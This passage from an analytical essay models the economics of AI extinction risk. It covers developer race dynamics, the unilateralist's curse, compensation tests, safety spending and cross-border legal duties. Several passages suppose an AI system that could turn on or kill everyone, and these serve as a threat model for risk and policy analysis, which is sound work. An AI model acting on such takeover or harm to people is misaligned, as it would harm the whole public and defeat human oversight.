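A gamma below 1 would reverse the effect of wealth, making people more willing to take risks as they got richer. With a gamma of 0.7, the lowest value Growiec and Prettner consider, the same owner has a v of about 4, compared with 6 for the average American. At 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, this person would never switch the AI off, even though it would eventually kill everyone. A gamma this low would help explain why AI leaders accept the risk, but Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates of individuals' gamma are above 1, and nobody has shown that AI leaders' gamma is lower.

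Longer life is a more plausible selfish motive for the rich. Money can't buy them many more years today, and being rich doesn't reduce the risk worth taking for extra years, because wealth raises the value of life with and without AI by the same proportion. But this motive is just as strong for anyone with the same number of years left, so it can't explain why owners would be in more of a hurry than their customers, unless the owners expect more from AI medicine.

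Status could matter too. Only one person can be the first to build superintelligence, and the appeal of being first needn't fade as a person gets richer. Unlike a cure for cancer, that person's status is worth nothing to the public.

General optimism about AI is a poor explanation, since 10 to 25 percent is well above the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. But a leader can think AI is very dangerous and still believe that their own company would handle it more safely than the others, though at most one leader can be right about this.

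### "Others will build it anyway"

The belief that someone else will build AI can make a cautious person join a race they wish had never started. Suppose a chief executive rates the world without advanced AI at 100 and extinction at zero. A good AI future is worth 130 if their own company wins the race and 110 if a rival does. Rivals are already building AI, with a 19 percent risk of killing everyone, so staying out is worth

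0.81 × 110 = 89

Joining would raise the risk to 20 percent and give the company a one in three chance of winning. The average value of a good outcome is then about 117, so joining is worth

0.80 × 117 = 93

The executive joins the race, although they would prefer that nobody built AI. If they could decide for everyone, they would accept a risk of at most 14 percent for a race on these terms, so it would be wrong to infer from their joining that they would accept 20 percent.

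This reasoning depends on what the rivals would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and is therefore not in an actor's own interest. In the example, if joining led the rivals to cut corners, raising the risk to 24 percent instead of 20, the executive would do slightly better by staying out.

Rivals might also hold back for selfish reasons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits. When this danger is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer in their interest, and they can keep holding back without government intervention.

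For a truce between two AI companies to hold, both have to agree that the danger is high and see how far ahead the other is. If they can hide their progress for a while, a company that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Gan estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from companies wanting to beat rivals. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. That payoff leaves out the public's gains and losses.

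The companies race partly because each wants the prize for leading and partly because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the prize, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then sets the pull of the prize so that the model's companies race that fast. The shares therefore depend on how strong the pull would have to be to fit that scenario, and Gan does not measure how strong it actually is.

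### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, the most optimistic one could still wrongly decide to launch AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). It arises when several actors can each do something that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do more good than harm.

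Suppose a launch would do more harm than good, and each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them launches is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for the total risk from repeated releases. If p is 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent for five actors and 65 percent for ten. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased, because the actor with the largest error in favour of launching decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't.

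The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they all made the same ones, the chance of a mistaken launch would stay at 10 percent however many companies there were. The real chance is probably somewhere between 10 percent and the formula's result.

One remedy is for each actor to require stronger evidence when more people could act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone actor should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four actors should wait until their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In effect, each considers what being the only one in favour would imply about their own estimate. Another remedy is a majority vote. If five actors each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 41 percent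 chance that at least one is wrong, but less than a 1 percent chance that at least three are.

Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with letting only those able to launch a project vote on it. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who did would favour going ahead. This applies strongly to AI, since few people who think superintelligence should never exist run companies that try to build it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that giving everyone affected a vote may be fairer, but they leave the question open.

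The curse also works in reverse. If every country had to approve a launch, a single country that overestimated the danger could block one that would benefit everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own proposal. Much progress came from people who defied the majority, and a rule of deferring to one's peers might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action, so the curse happened to offset that hostility. A society can also learn from a maverick's mistake only if it survives, as Australia did after rabbits were introduced, and it might not survive a mistake with AI.

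### Does more competition make AI more dangerous?

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as the number of developers grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-interested companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, while safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

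In the model, a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could also explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that slowed all companies would relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety.

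Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous only when the market is above the critical size. In a market with fewer competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small market.

Competition has a different effect in Polborn's earlier model. Each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its AI, and the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. A competitor that is more careful than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up with equally loose restrictions. The most reckless competitor, meaning the one that values victory most relative to survival, determines how loose those restrictions are, however cautious the others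 are.

In that model, a race between two players is the most dangerous, provided that even the most reckless player fears catastrophe more than they value winning. With more rivals, loosening the rules a little is less likely to change who wins. But this result assumes that the most reckless player's attitude stays the same as rivals are added. If attitudes vary, each new competitor raises the chance that someone in the race is extremely reckless.

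The two models differ mainly in where the danger comes from. If the danger depends only on the least careful company, adding a cautious tenth company doesn't increase it. If every company adds some danger or diverts resources from safety, the tenth makes things worse. The second assumption seems to fit AI better, since an accident could happen at any company. Total risk also rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculates.

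Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider mergers as a remedy. Mergers might slow the race, but they would leave the decision to even fewer people, whose personal attitudes to risk would matter more. A company could also commit to going slowly. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should respond by slowing down too, and that all of them can benefit. In Gan's analysis, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

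### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Experts don't think the people most exposed to AI's risks should be the ones who have to control them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, from false information to AI-assisted weapons, they rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups were and how responsible each group was for addressing the risk.

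| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI users and affected members of the public | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which people take more risk when others bear the harm. They note that the same gap exists in aviation and nuclear power, where strict standards, enforcement and liability help close it. These mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

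The experts also rated competition between developers among the five most severe risks. They gave it a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 7 percent chance if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

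Moral hazard also differs between extinction and lesser harms. A chief executive can escape most of the harm from job losses or fraud, but not from extinction. With extinction, owners differ from the public only in what they stand to gain and in being able to choose whether to take the risk.

More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

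The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report doesn't show what most staff think. But it is evidence that people with similar information, and often a financial stake in the same company, can disagree sharply about what to do. Executives make the decision, and employees who disagree can argue against it or resign.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, a company can endanger the public by training a model it never releases, and people outside the company may not know there was a decision to make.

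## Whether gainers could compensate those at risk

If AI makes its owners rich enough, they could pay everyone else to accept the risk and still be better off. Economists have a test for such cases, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 and John Hicks endorsed the same year. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

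The compensation test does not require the gainers to pay those who lose. If they do pay, no one ends up worse off, and the change is a Pareto improvement. Without payment it is only a potential Pareto improvement, which is why, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, some economists call this the potential Pareto improvement test.

*The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024) gives the example of a rich man, Dives, who dislikes seeing Lazarus's hovel from his castle. Dives would pay a large sum to have it out of sight, and Lazarus is so poor that he would move to a worse neighbourhood for that sum. Evicting Lazarus without paying him therefore passes the test, because Dives could compensate him, even though Dives gains only a slightly better view and Lazarus loses a lot.

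### The price of a risk

A person's willingness to accept a risk is the smallest payment for which they would take it on, and their willingness to pay is the most they would give up to avoid it. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. On average one of them would otherwise die, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is the American figure behind the value-of-life ratio of 6.

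A large risk needs a separate calculation, because people want more for each percentage point as the danger grows. Let x be a one-off risk of extinction and c a person's yearly consumption if AI succeeds. With death at zero, the payment exactly offsets the risk when

(1 − x) × u(c) = u(today)

With log utility, a year of the average American's life has a utility of 6 today, and multiplying their consumption by m adds ln m. The equation becomes

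(1 − x) × (6 + ln m) = 6

and solving for ln m gives

ln m = 6x/(1 − x)

To be compensated for a 10 percent risk, a person needs 95 percent more consumption for the rest of their life, since e^(0.6/0.9) is about 1.95.

With a gamma of 2, a year has a utility of 7 − 1/m, and the same steps give

1/m = 7 − 6/(1 − x)

For a 10 percent risk, the right-hand side is one third, so the person needs three times today's consumption to accept the risk. The right-hand side reaches zero at a risk of one in seven, which is the 14 percent limit given earlier. Above that limit, no sum is enough.

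| Risk of extinction | Consumption needed, gamma of 1 | Consumption needed, gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times today's | 1.06 times today's |
| 5% | 1.37 times | 1.46 times |
| 10% | 1.95 times | 3 times |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 33% | 20 times | No sum is enough |

A bold person and a cautious person want almost the same payment to accept a 1 percent risk, but vastly different payments to accept the 10 to 25 percent risk that some AI leaders have mentioned.

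The test can still be very permissive. Suppose the three people who consume $4,000, $40,000 and $400,000 a year have log utility, and AI makes only the richest better off, raising their consumption 55-fold to $22 million. At a 30 percent risk of extinction, the richest person needs $14 million a year to be no worse off, the middle person needs an extra $483,000, and the poorest needs an extra $15,500. The richest could pay both and still have over $7 million more than they need, so AI passes. If the payments aren't made, the other two face a 30 percent chance of death and gain nothing. The highest risk that passes is about 32 percent, nearly the same as the 31 percent allowed under Negishi weights and far above the 18 percent allowed under equal weights.

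### Who has to pay whom

Willingness to pay to remove a risk and willingness to accept payment for taking it on are close for small risks. They are far apart for large ones because people can't pay more than they have, but the amount they can demand is unlimited. An average American who already faces a risk x would give up consumption to remove it until ln m = −6x, where m is the fraction of consumption they keep. They would pay $2,300 a year to remove a 1 percent risk and want $2,500 a year to take it on. For a 10 percent risk, they would pay $18,000 and want $38,000.

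The outcome can therefore depend on who starts with the right to decide. Suppose that AI carries a 10 percent risk and would bring its developers a net gain of $30,000 a year for each member of the public. If the public has a right not to face the risk, each person would want $38,000 to accept it, which is more than the developers can pay, so AI stops. If the developers have a right to go ahead, they would want $30,000 per person to stop, but the public would offer only $18,000, so AI continues. An economist who asks what people would pay for safety has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the developers have the right to go ahead.

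### Paying before the gains exist

When a chemical plant kills people, its owners can pay the victims' families, and courts can force them to. The prospect of paying also gives owners a reason to be careful. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation, receive it or sue for it.

The payments in the table go only to survivors, and only if AI has harmed no one. They amount to a promise that people who bear the risk now will be paid part of the gains later. Someone who trusts that promise can reasonably accept it, but by the time the money is due, the danger will be over and the public will have nothing left to bargain with. Giving people shares in AI companies beforehand would help, but only if courts and governments could still enforce ownership against whoever controlled a superintelligence.

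Paying in cash beforehand removes the need for trust, but the money has to come from an economy that AI has not yet enriched. Suppose a 10 percent risk is ten years away, and an average American with 40 years left spreads the payment evenly over the rest of their life. To accept the risk, they would need 63 percent more consumption each year, or about $1 million in total. American output is only about $85,000 per person per year. A company could borrow against future profits, but a whole society can't pay everyone today with goods it won't produce for another decade.

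### A lower price for poor people

The compensation people would need to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction varies widely with how much they consume, even though they would all lose the same thing. The average American would need about $2,500 a year. Someone who consumes $4,000 a year would need only 3.8 percent more consumption, or about $150 a year, while someone who consumes $400,000 a year would need about $35,000.

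Defenders of these prices argue that people themselves would accept them. An extra $150 may buy medicine or schooling for a poor family, and refusing the deal on their behalf leaves them worse off by their own judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that people gain little from having to pay for protection they don't think is worth the cost.

That defence works only if the compensation is paid. Otherwise, the small sum the poor person would accept only makes the risk to them count for less. Compensating all three people for a 1 percent risk would take roughly $38,000 a year, and the poorest person's share of that is 0.4 percent, so doubling what they need would hardly change the result.

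Governments use such prices. Broome reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from carbon emissions in 2023, it counted one Swiss life as worth about 20 Bangladeshi lives, and justified this by citing the Kaldor-Hicks test. Within the United States, the agency values every life equally, although rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones.

Broome would instead treat a year of healthy life as equally valuable for everyone and weight people's money to match. In the example, a dollar would count about 16 times as much for the poorest person as for the average American, and about a fourteenth as much for the richest. If only the richest person gained from AI, that person would have to gain roughly $105,000 a year, instead of $38,000, to justify a 1 percent risk to all three. Broome admits that a healthy year may be somewhat better for a rich person,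 but notes that happiness rises far less than in proportion to income.

### Broome's argument about known victims

An older objection applies even when the gainers do pay. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considers a government project that is certain to kill someone, though nobody knows who. Each person might accept a modest sum for a small extra risk, but no sum would be enough for a victim who knew they would die and couldn't leave the money to anyone. The economist E. J. Mishan had avoided this problem by pricing the risk of death instead of the death.

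Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. If a computer put the victims' names in a sealed box, the project would pass the test only while the box stayed closed, though the same people would die either way. A project that killed a thousand unknown people could look better than one that killed a single known person. If people ignored risks as small as one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and count the cost as zero.

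Broome concludes that the compensation test can't be used to judge deadly projects, because money as a measuring rod is "not long enough to encompass life and death". Such a project could still be right, since one death might spare millions of people great suffering. Even if no sum of money could make up for a death, it wouldn't follow that life is infinitely valuable. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that fine weather is infinitely valuable.

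The best reply to Broome is that he has found a fault in using money as the measure, not in judging risks beforehand. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) illustrates this with a model of two people. Suppose each has wealth of 100, a project would give each another 40, and each values a gamble by its expected wealth. If both face a 25 percent risk of death, each needs 33 in compensation, which is less than the gain of 40, so the project passes. If everyone knows that one of them faces the whole risk, at 50 percent, that person needs 100 and the other needs nothing. The average is then 50, which is more than the gain, so the project fails. Yet average expected welfare is 105 in both cases, compared with 100 without the project, so the information has changed only the compensation needed.

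Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, takes the middle position that pricing risks beforehand is legitimate when they are small but not when they are large. The extinction figures show why, because the cost of each percentage point rises with the risk. For the average American with log utility, it is $2,500 a year at a risk of 1 percent, $3,800 at 10 percent and $23,000 at one in three. *How to value a person's life* compares this to measuring with a rod that keeps changing length. A 1 percent risk of extinction may be small enough to price this way, but a 20 percent risk surely is not.

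Other writers agree with the original argument. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* argues that when a policy will probably kill someone, showing that people would accept payment for the risk is not enough.

### If anyone dies, everyone does

The most troubling part of Broome's argument is that the government knows in advance that the full facts would rule out the project. This does not apply to extinction risk, because nobody is certain to die. The sealed box would contain the word "everyone" or "no one" instead of a list of names, and if the risk were 10 percent, opening it would leave the decision unchanged nine times out of ten.

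Also, as long as everyone gains from AI when it succeeds, they would all want the same thing on opening the box, whatever it contains. But the objection still applies in full if AI kills some people and spares others, as an engineered pandemic might.

Two features of extinction still make compensation harder. First, it leaves no heirs. People who care about their heirs may otherwise put a finite price even on certain death, because the money can go to their family. In an example from *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (Feldman 1997), someone with $25,000 to spend and a statistical value of life of $5 million would need another $67.5 million in their estate to be indifferent between living and dying. Second, extinction puts everyone at risk, so even a tiny probability means many expected deaths. If everyone ignored a one in ten million risk, a developer could impose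 it on all eight billion people without compensating anyone, even though it amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Broome's complaint about ignorance also has force if someone could investigate the AI system before launch. How a finished system works may already determine whether it would turn on people, even if nobody can yet tell. Suppose AI would raise consumption by 95 percent for someone with log utility, exactly enough to offset a 10 percent risk. Launching without investigating would leave them no better off. Investigating first, and launching only if the system is safe, would be as good for them as an 82 percent rise in consumption with no risk. A developer that could have investigated but instead pays people to take the gamble is paying too little for their consent.

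### Approving a change and then its undoing

The Kaldor-Hicks test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose that without AI, Ann has two fields and Bob has one robot. With AI, Ann has one field and Bob has two robots. Robots work best on fields, so Ann and Bob would each rather have one field and one robot than two of either.

Introducing AI passes the test. Bob could give Ann a robot. She would then have a field and a robot instead of two fields, and he would still have one robot. But abolishing AI also passes. Ann would get her second field back and could give it to Bob. He would then have a field and a robot instead of two robots, and she would still have one field. Each situation therefore counts as an improvement on the other under the test.

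The contradiction arises because no one is actually compensated. If Bob had given Ann the robot, she would be better off than before and no one would be worse off, so going back could not also be an improvement for everyone.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that this rule also fails, because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Critics have used cases where a change and its reversal both pass the compensation test to attack cost-benefit analysis as a whole, and *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes one who thinks they invalidate the test. That may be an overreaction for a small project such as a new bypass. But these reversals become possible when a change alters who owns what and how much different goods are worth, and advanced AI could do both on a huge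 scale.

Most practical analyses approximate the compensation test by adding up what the gainers would pay and subtracting what the losers would accept, all at current prices. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the result can be positive even when the gainers could not fully compensate the losers, because the compensation payments would change prices.

### What people would pay to reduce the risk

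If AI is coming anyway, the practical question is how much people would pay to make it safer. Jones (2025) approached this question by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output as people cut back on economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death would be worth $30,000 per person, about nine times 4 percent of today's annual output per person. The comparison is loose because Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, and the cutbacks prevented only some of the deaths. By the same arithmetic, which counts only people alive today, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 per person, more than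 a year's output per person.

How much to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years. Research could eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output on it would eliminate a quarter. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

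Spending 15.8 percent of output appears to be far too much for a 1 percent risk. Over ten years, it adds up to about 1.6 years of output. Jones values the rest of an average life, ten years from now, at roughly 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years. The programme would therefore cost about four times as much as its benefit is worth. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in decades of output, which overstates the value of safety tenfold.

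With matching units, spending nothing is best at a risk of 1 percent, and spending becomes worthwhile at about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the median estimate of AI researchers in 2023, the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of output a year. At 10 percent it is 15.8 percent, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 1 percent. Large spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts the researchers' estimate, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and the research is no more effective than assumed here.

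Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was zero in about a third of the runs. These results have the same problem with units. Counting future generations would push the amounts back up. In the main case, giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises Jones's figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

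In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year, which he said was far above current spending. One of his ideas is to tax the chips that run AI and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would make developers pay before taking the risk, while there are still people to benefit. If the research worked, it would reduce the danger equally for someone living on $4,000 a year and someone living on $400,000.

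## Countries that bear the risk but gain little

A chip tax in the United States could pay for research that makes everyone safer, but most of the people it would protect live in other countries. They have no say over the tax or the danger, and their governments can't remove the danger by passing laws at home.

### When one country decides for two

A country, like a person, can have an acceptance threshold. Suppose two countries have equal populations, log utility and the living standards of the average American, so the value of a year of life, v, is 6 in both. One of them develops AI. If it succeeds, its citizens become 55 times richer and their v rises from 6 to 10. The other country may share the gain or miss out. A world planner adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight.

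| What the other country gains | Developer's threshold | Other country's threshold | World planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 2.7 times its present income | 40% | 14% | 29% |
| 55 times its present income | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the true risk is 30 percent and the other country gains nothing, the expected value of a year rises from 6 to 7 in the developer country and falls from 6 to 4.2 in the other. The total falls from 12 to 11.2, so the planner would refuse. But the developer country's government would go ahead if it counted only its own citizens. Economists call harm to people outside the decision an externality.

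The gap between the planner's threshold and the developer's is wider when the developer country is smaller. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If only that share of people gained from AI and everyone started with the same living standards, the planner's threshold would be 2.6 percent, while the developer's would still be 40 percent.

The gap can be even wider when a country decides year by year. At 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the developer would run its AI for 40 years, as before. A planner who counts both countries would never switch it on, because including the other country doubles the first year's expected loss from 6 to 12 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain stays at 10 percent.

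National self-interest can also make a country too cautious. Suppose AI's main product is medicine that anyone can copy, and everyone who receives it has 60 years left to live. If citizens of the developer country would otherwise have 40 years left, that country would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. Another country whose citizens would otherwise have 30 years left would accept up to 50 percent, and the planner would accept up to 42 percent. Whether outsiders would want more or less risk than the developer therefore depends on how much of the benefit reaches them.

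### Would poor countries accept more risk?

Jones expects poor countries to tolerate more risk, but only if AI greatly raises their living standards, according to SIEPR. In the rule g > vδ, v is the number of percentage points of extra growth (g) a country needs for each percentage point of yearly risk (δ). It is 6 for the United States and 3.7 for a country with a tenth of US consumption, so the poorer country will accept more risk than the United States only if it gets at least 62 percent as much extra growth. For a country where people consume $1,000 a year, v is about 2.3 and that threshold is 39 percent.

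Recent forecasts put the poorest countries' share close to those levels. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), bases its estimates of each region's gains on how much of the region's work AI can affect, how well prepared its institutions and workers are, and whether it can get the technology. In the paper's optimistic case, AI raises output after ten years by 5.4 percent in the United States, 3.5 percent in China and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. In its pessimistic case, the gains are about a third as large.

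With unrestricted access to AI, low-income countries would thus get about half as much extra growth as the United States. Cerutti and colleagues also consider a case in which export controls or similar barriers halve the productivity gains of poorer countries other than China. The US gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. The table converts the optimistic forecasts into yearly risk limits, assuming the US gain stays at 5.4 percent.

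| Yearly consumption | Highest yearly risk worth taking, open access | Highest yearly risk worth taking, restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (US average) | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| $4,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.05% |
| $1,000 | 0.12% | Under 0.08% |

The very poorest would accept slightly more risk than Americans with open access, as Jones suggests, but less with restricted access. The figures for $1,000 assume log utility, because the model breaks down for people that poor when gamma is higher. All the limits are tiny because Cerutti and colleagues are modelling roughly the gains from useful office software, rather than from machines that replace human labour. Gains of that size would not justify a 1 percent yearly risk for anyone.

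The World Bank is more hopeful. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), it says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7 percent in rich countries, while putting only 4.5 percent at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich countries.

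But the forecast depends on governments quickly improving electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people already use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income ones. Two months before calling AI a lifeline, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, wrote that it "could widen rather than narrow the gap" (quoted in Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026).

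AI could make some countries poorer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who would cost $150. That difference brings factories to poor countries, along with skills and technology that help those countries move on to better-paid work. If machines undercut the $3 worker, poor countries lose this way to develop. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave a similar warning in 2021, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, in *Disruption without Dividend?*, raise the possibility that poor countries will lose jobs to AI while weak digital infrastructure keeps them from becoming more productive. A country that expects to lose income from AI and gain nothing else has no reason to accept any catastrophe risk, however poor it is.

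### When the gains arrive late

Transformative AI would bring much larger gains, but poor countries might have to wait for them. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models catch-up growth for 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose income averages $4,200. In its main scenario, the leading economies automate almost everything within 15 years and reach growth of about 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

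The delay comes mostly from costs. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, it saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If machines must cost a tenth as much to compete with workers in poor countries as in rich ones, and their cost halves every three years, employers in poor countries will adopt them about ten years later.

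A ten-year delay matters far more when growth is fast. It makes an economy about 18 percent smaller than it would otherwise be if growth is 2 percent, and about 80 percent smaller if growth is 18 percent. This is roughly why developing countries in the model have, after 25 years, a fifth of the income that immediate adoption would have given them, though they are still much richer than today. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion, about $7,900 per person, or nearly two years of present income.

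The danger, however, would start immediately, even if the growth came ten years late. Take someone who consumes $4,200 a year and has 40 years left to live. If a one-off risk brought 10 percent growth at once, instead of flat income, they would accept a risk of up to 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for an average American with as many years left. If the growth started ten years late, the poorer person's limit would drop to 23 percent, so the delay would cancel the extra tolerance that comes from being poor. Someone with only ten years left would die before the growth started, so they would accept no risk.

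Assuming a fixed delay may be too optimistic. In the forum version of *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, Rasmus Andersen objects that many countries never fully caught up with earlier technologies. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. The essay's reply accepts this and adds that incomplete catch-up would widen the gap.

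### Years of life

The case for poor countries taking more risk is stronger when it rests on medical benefits than on financial ones. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. As Bostrom argues, the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining years of life but don't close it.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have an average of 35 years left to live in a poor country and 42 in a rich one. If AI added 20 years to every life, the poor country's threshold would be 36 percent and the rich country's 32. But if the treatments were expensive and added only five years in the poor country, its threshold would be 13 percent.

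A delay in getting life-extending treatment would matter less than a delay in income gains. Suppose people in the poor country eventually gained the 1,400-year life expectancy Bostrom assumes, but ten years after everyone else. About a quarter of them would die waiting, yet the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting would fall only from 97.5 to 96.7 percent. If its people never got the treatment, the answer would change completely. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question out, so his thresholds apply only to people who would get the treatment.

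### The law on harm across borders

International law has dealt with cross-border harm since a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, sent fumes over farms in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The International Court of Justice later confirmed a general duty to respect the environment of other states in its opinion on nuclear weapons (Institut de Droit International, 2023).

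Lawyers call this the no-harm principle, although it does not forbid all harm. Maljean-Dubois, a scholar of environmental law, describes it as a duty of due diligence, which means a state must take proper care to prevent harm, including by following certain procedures. A state that takes proper care and still causes a disaster may not have broken the rule.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on preventing cross-border harm. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone seems to qualify. The state where the activity takes place must assess the danger, notify countries likely to suffer and consult them about precautions. The states must seek a fair balance between the benefits of the activity and the possible harm to others,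 which resembles the world planner's calculation without the numbers. But if the consultations fail, the state may go ahead without the other countries' consent, after taking their interests into account.

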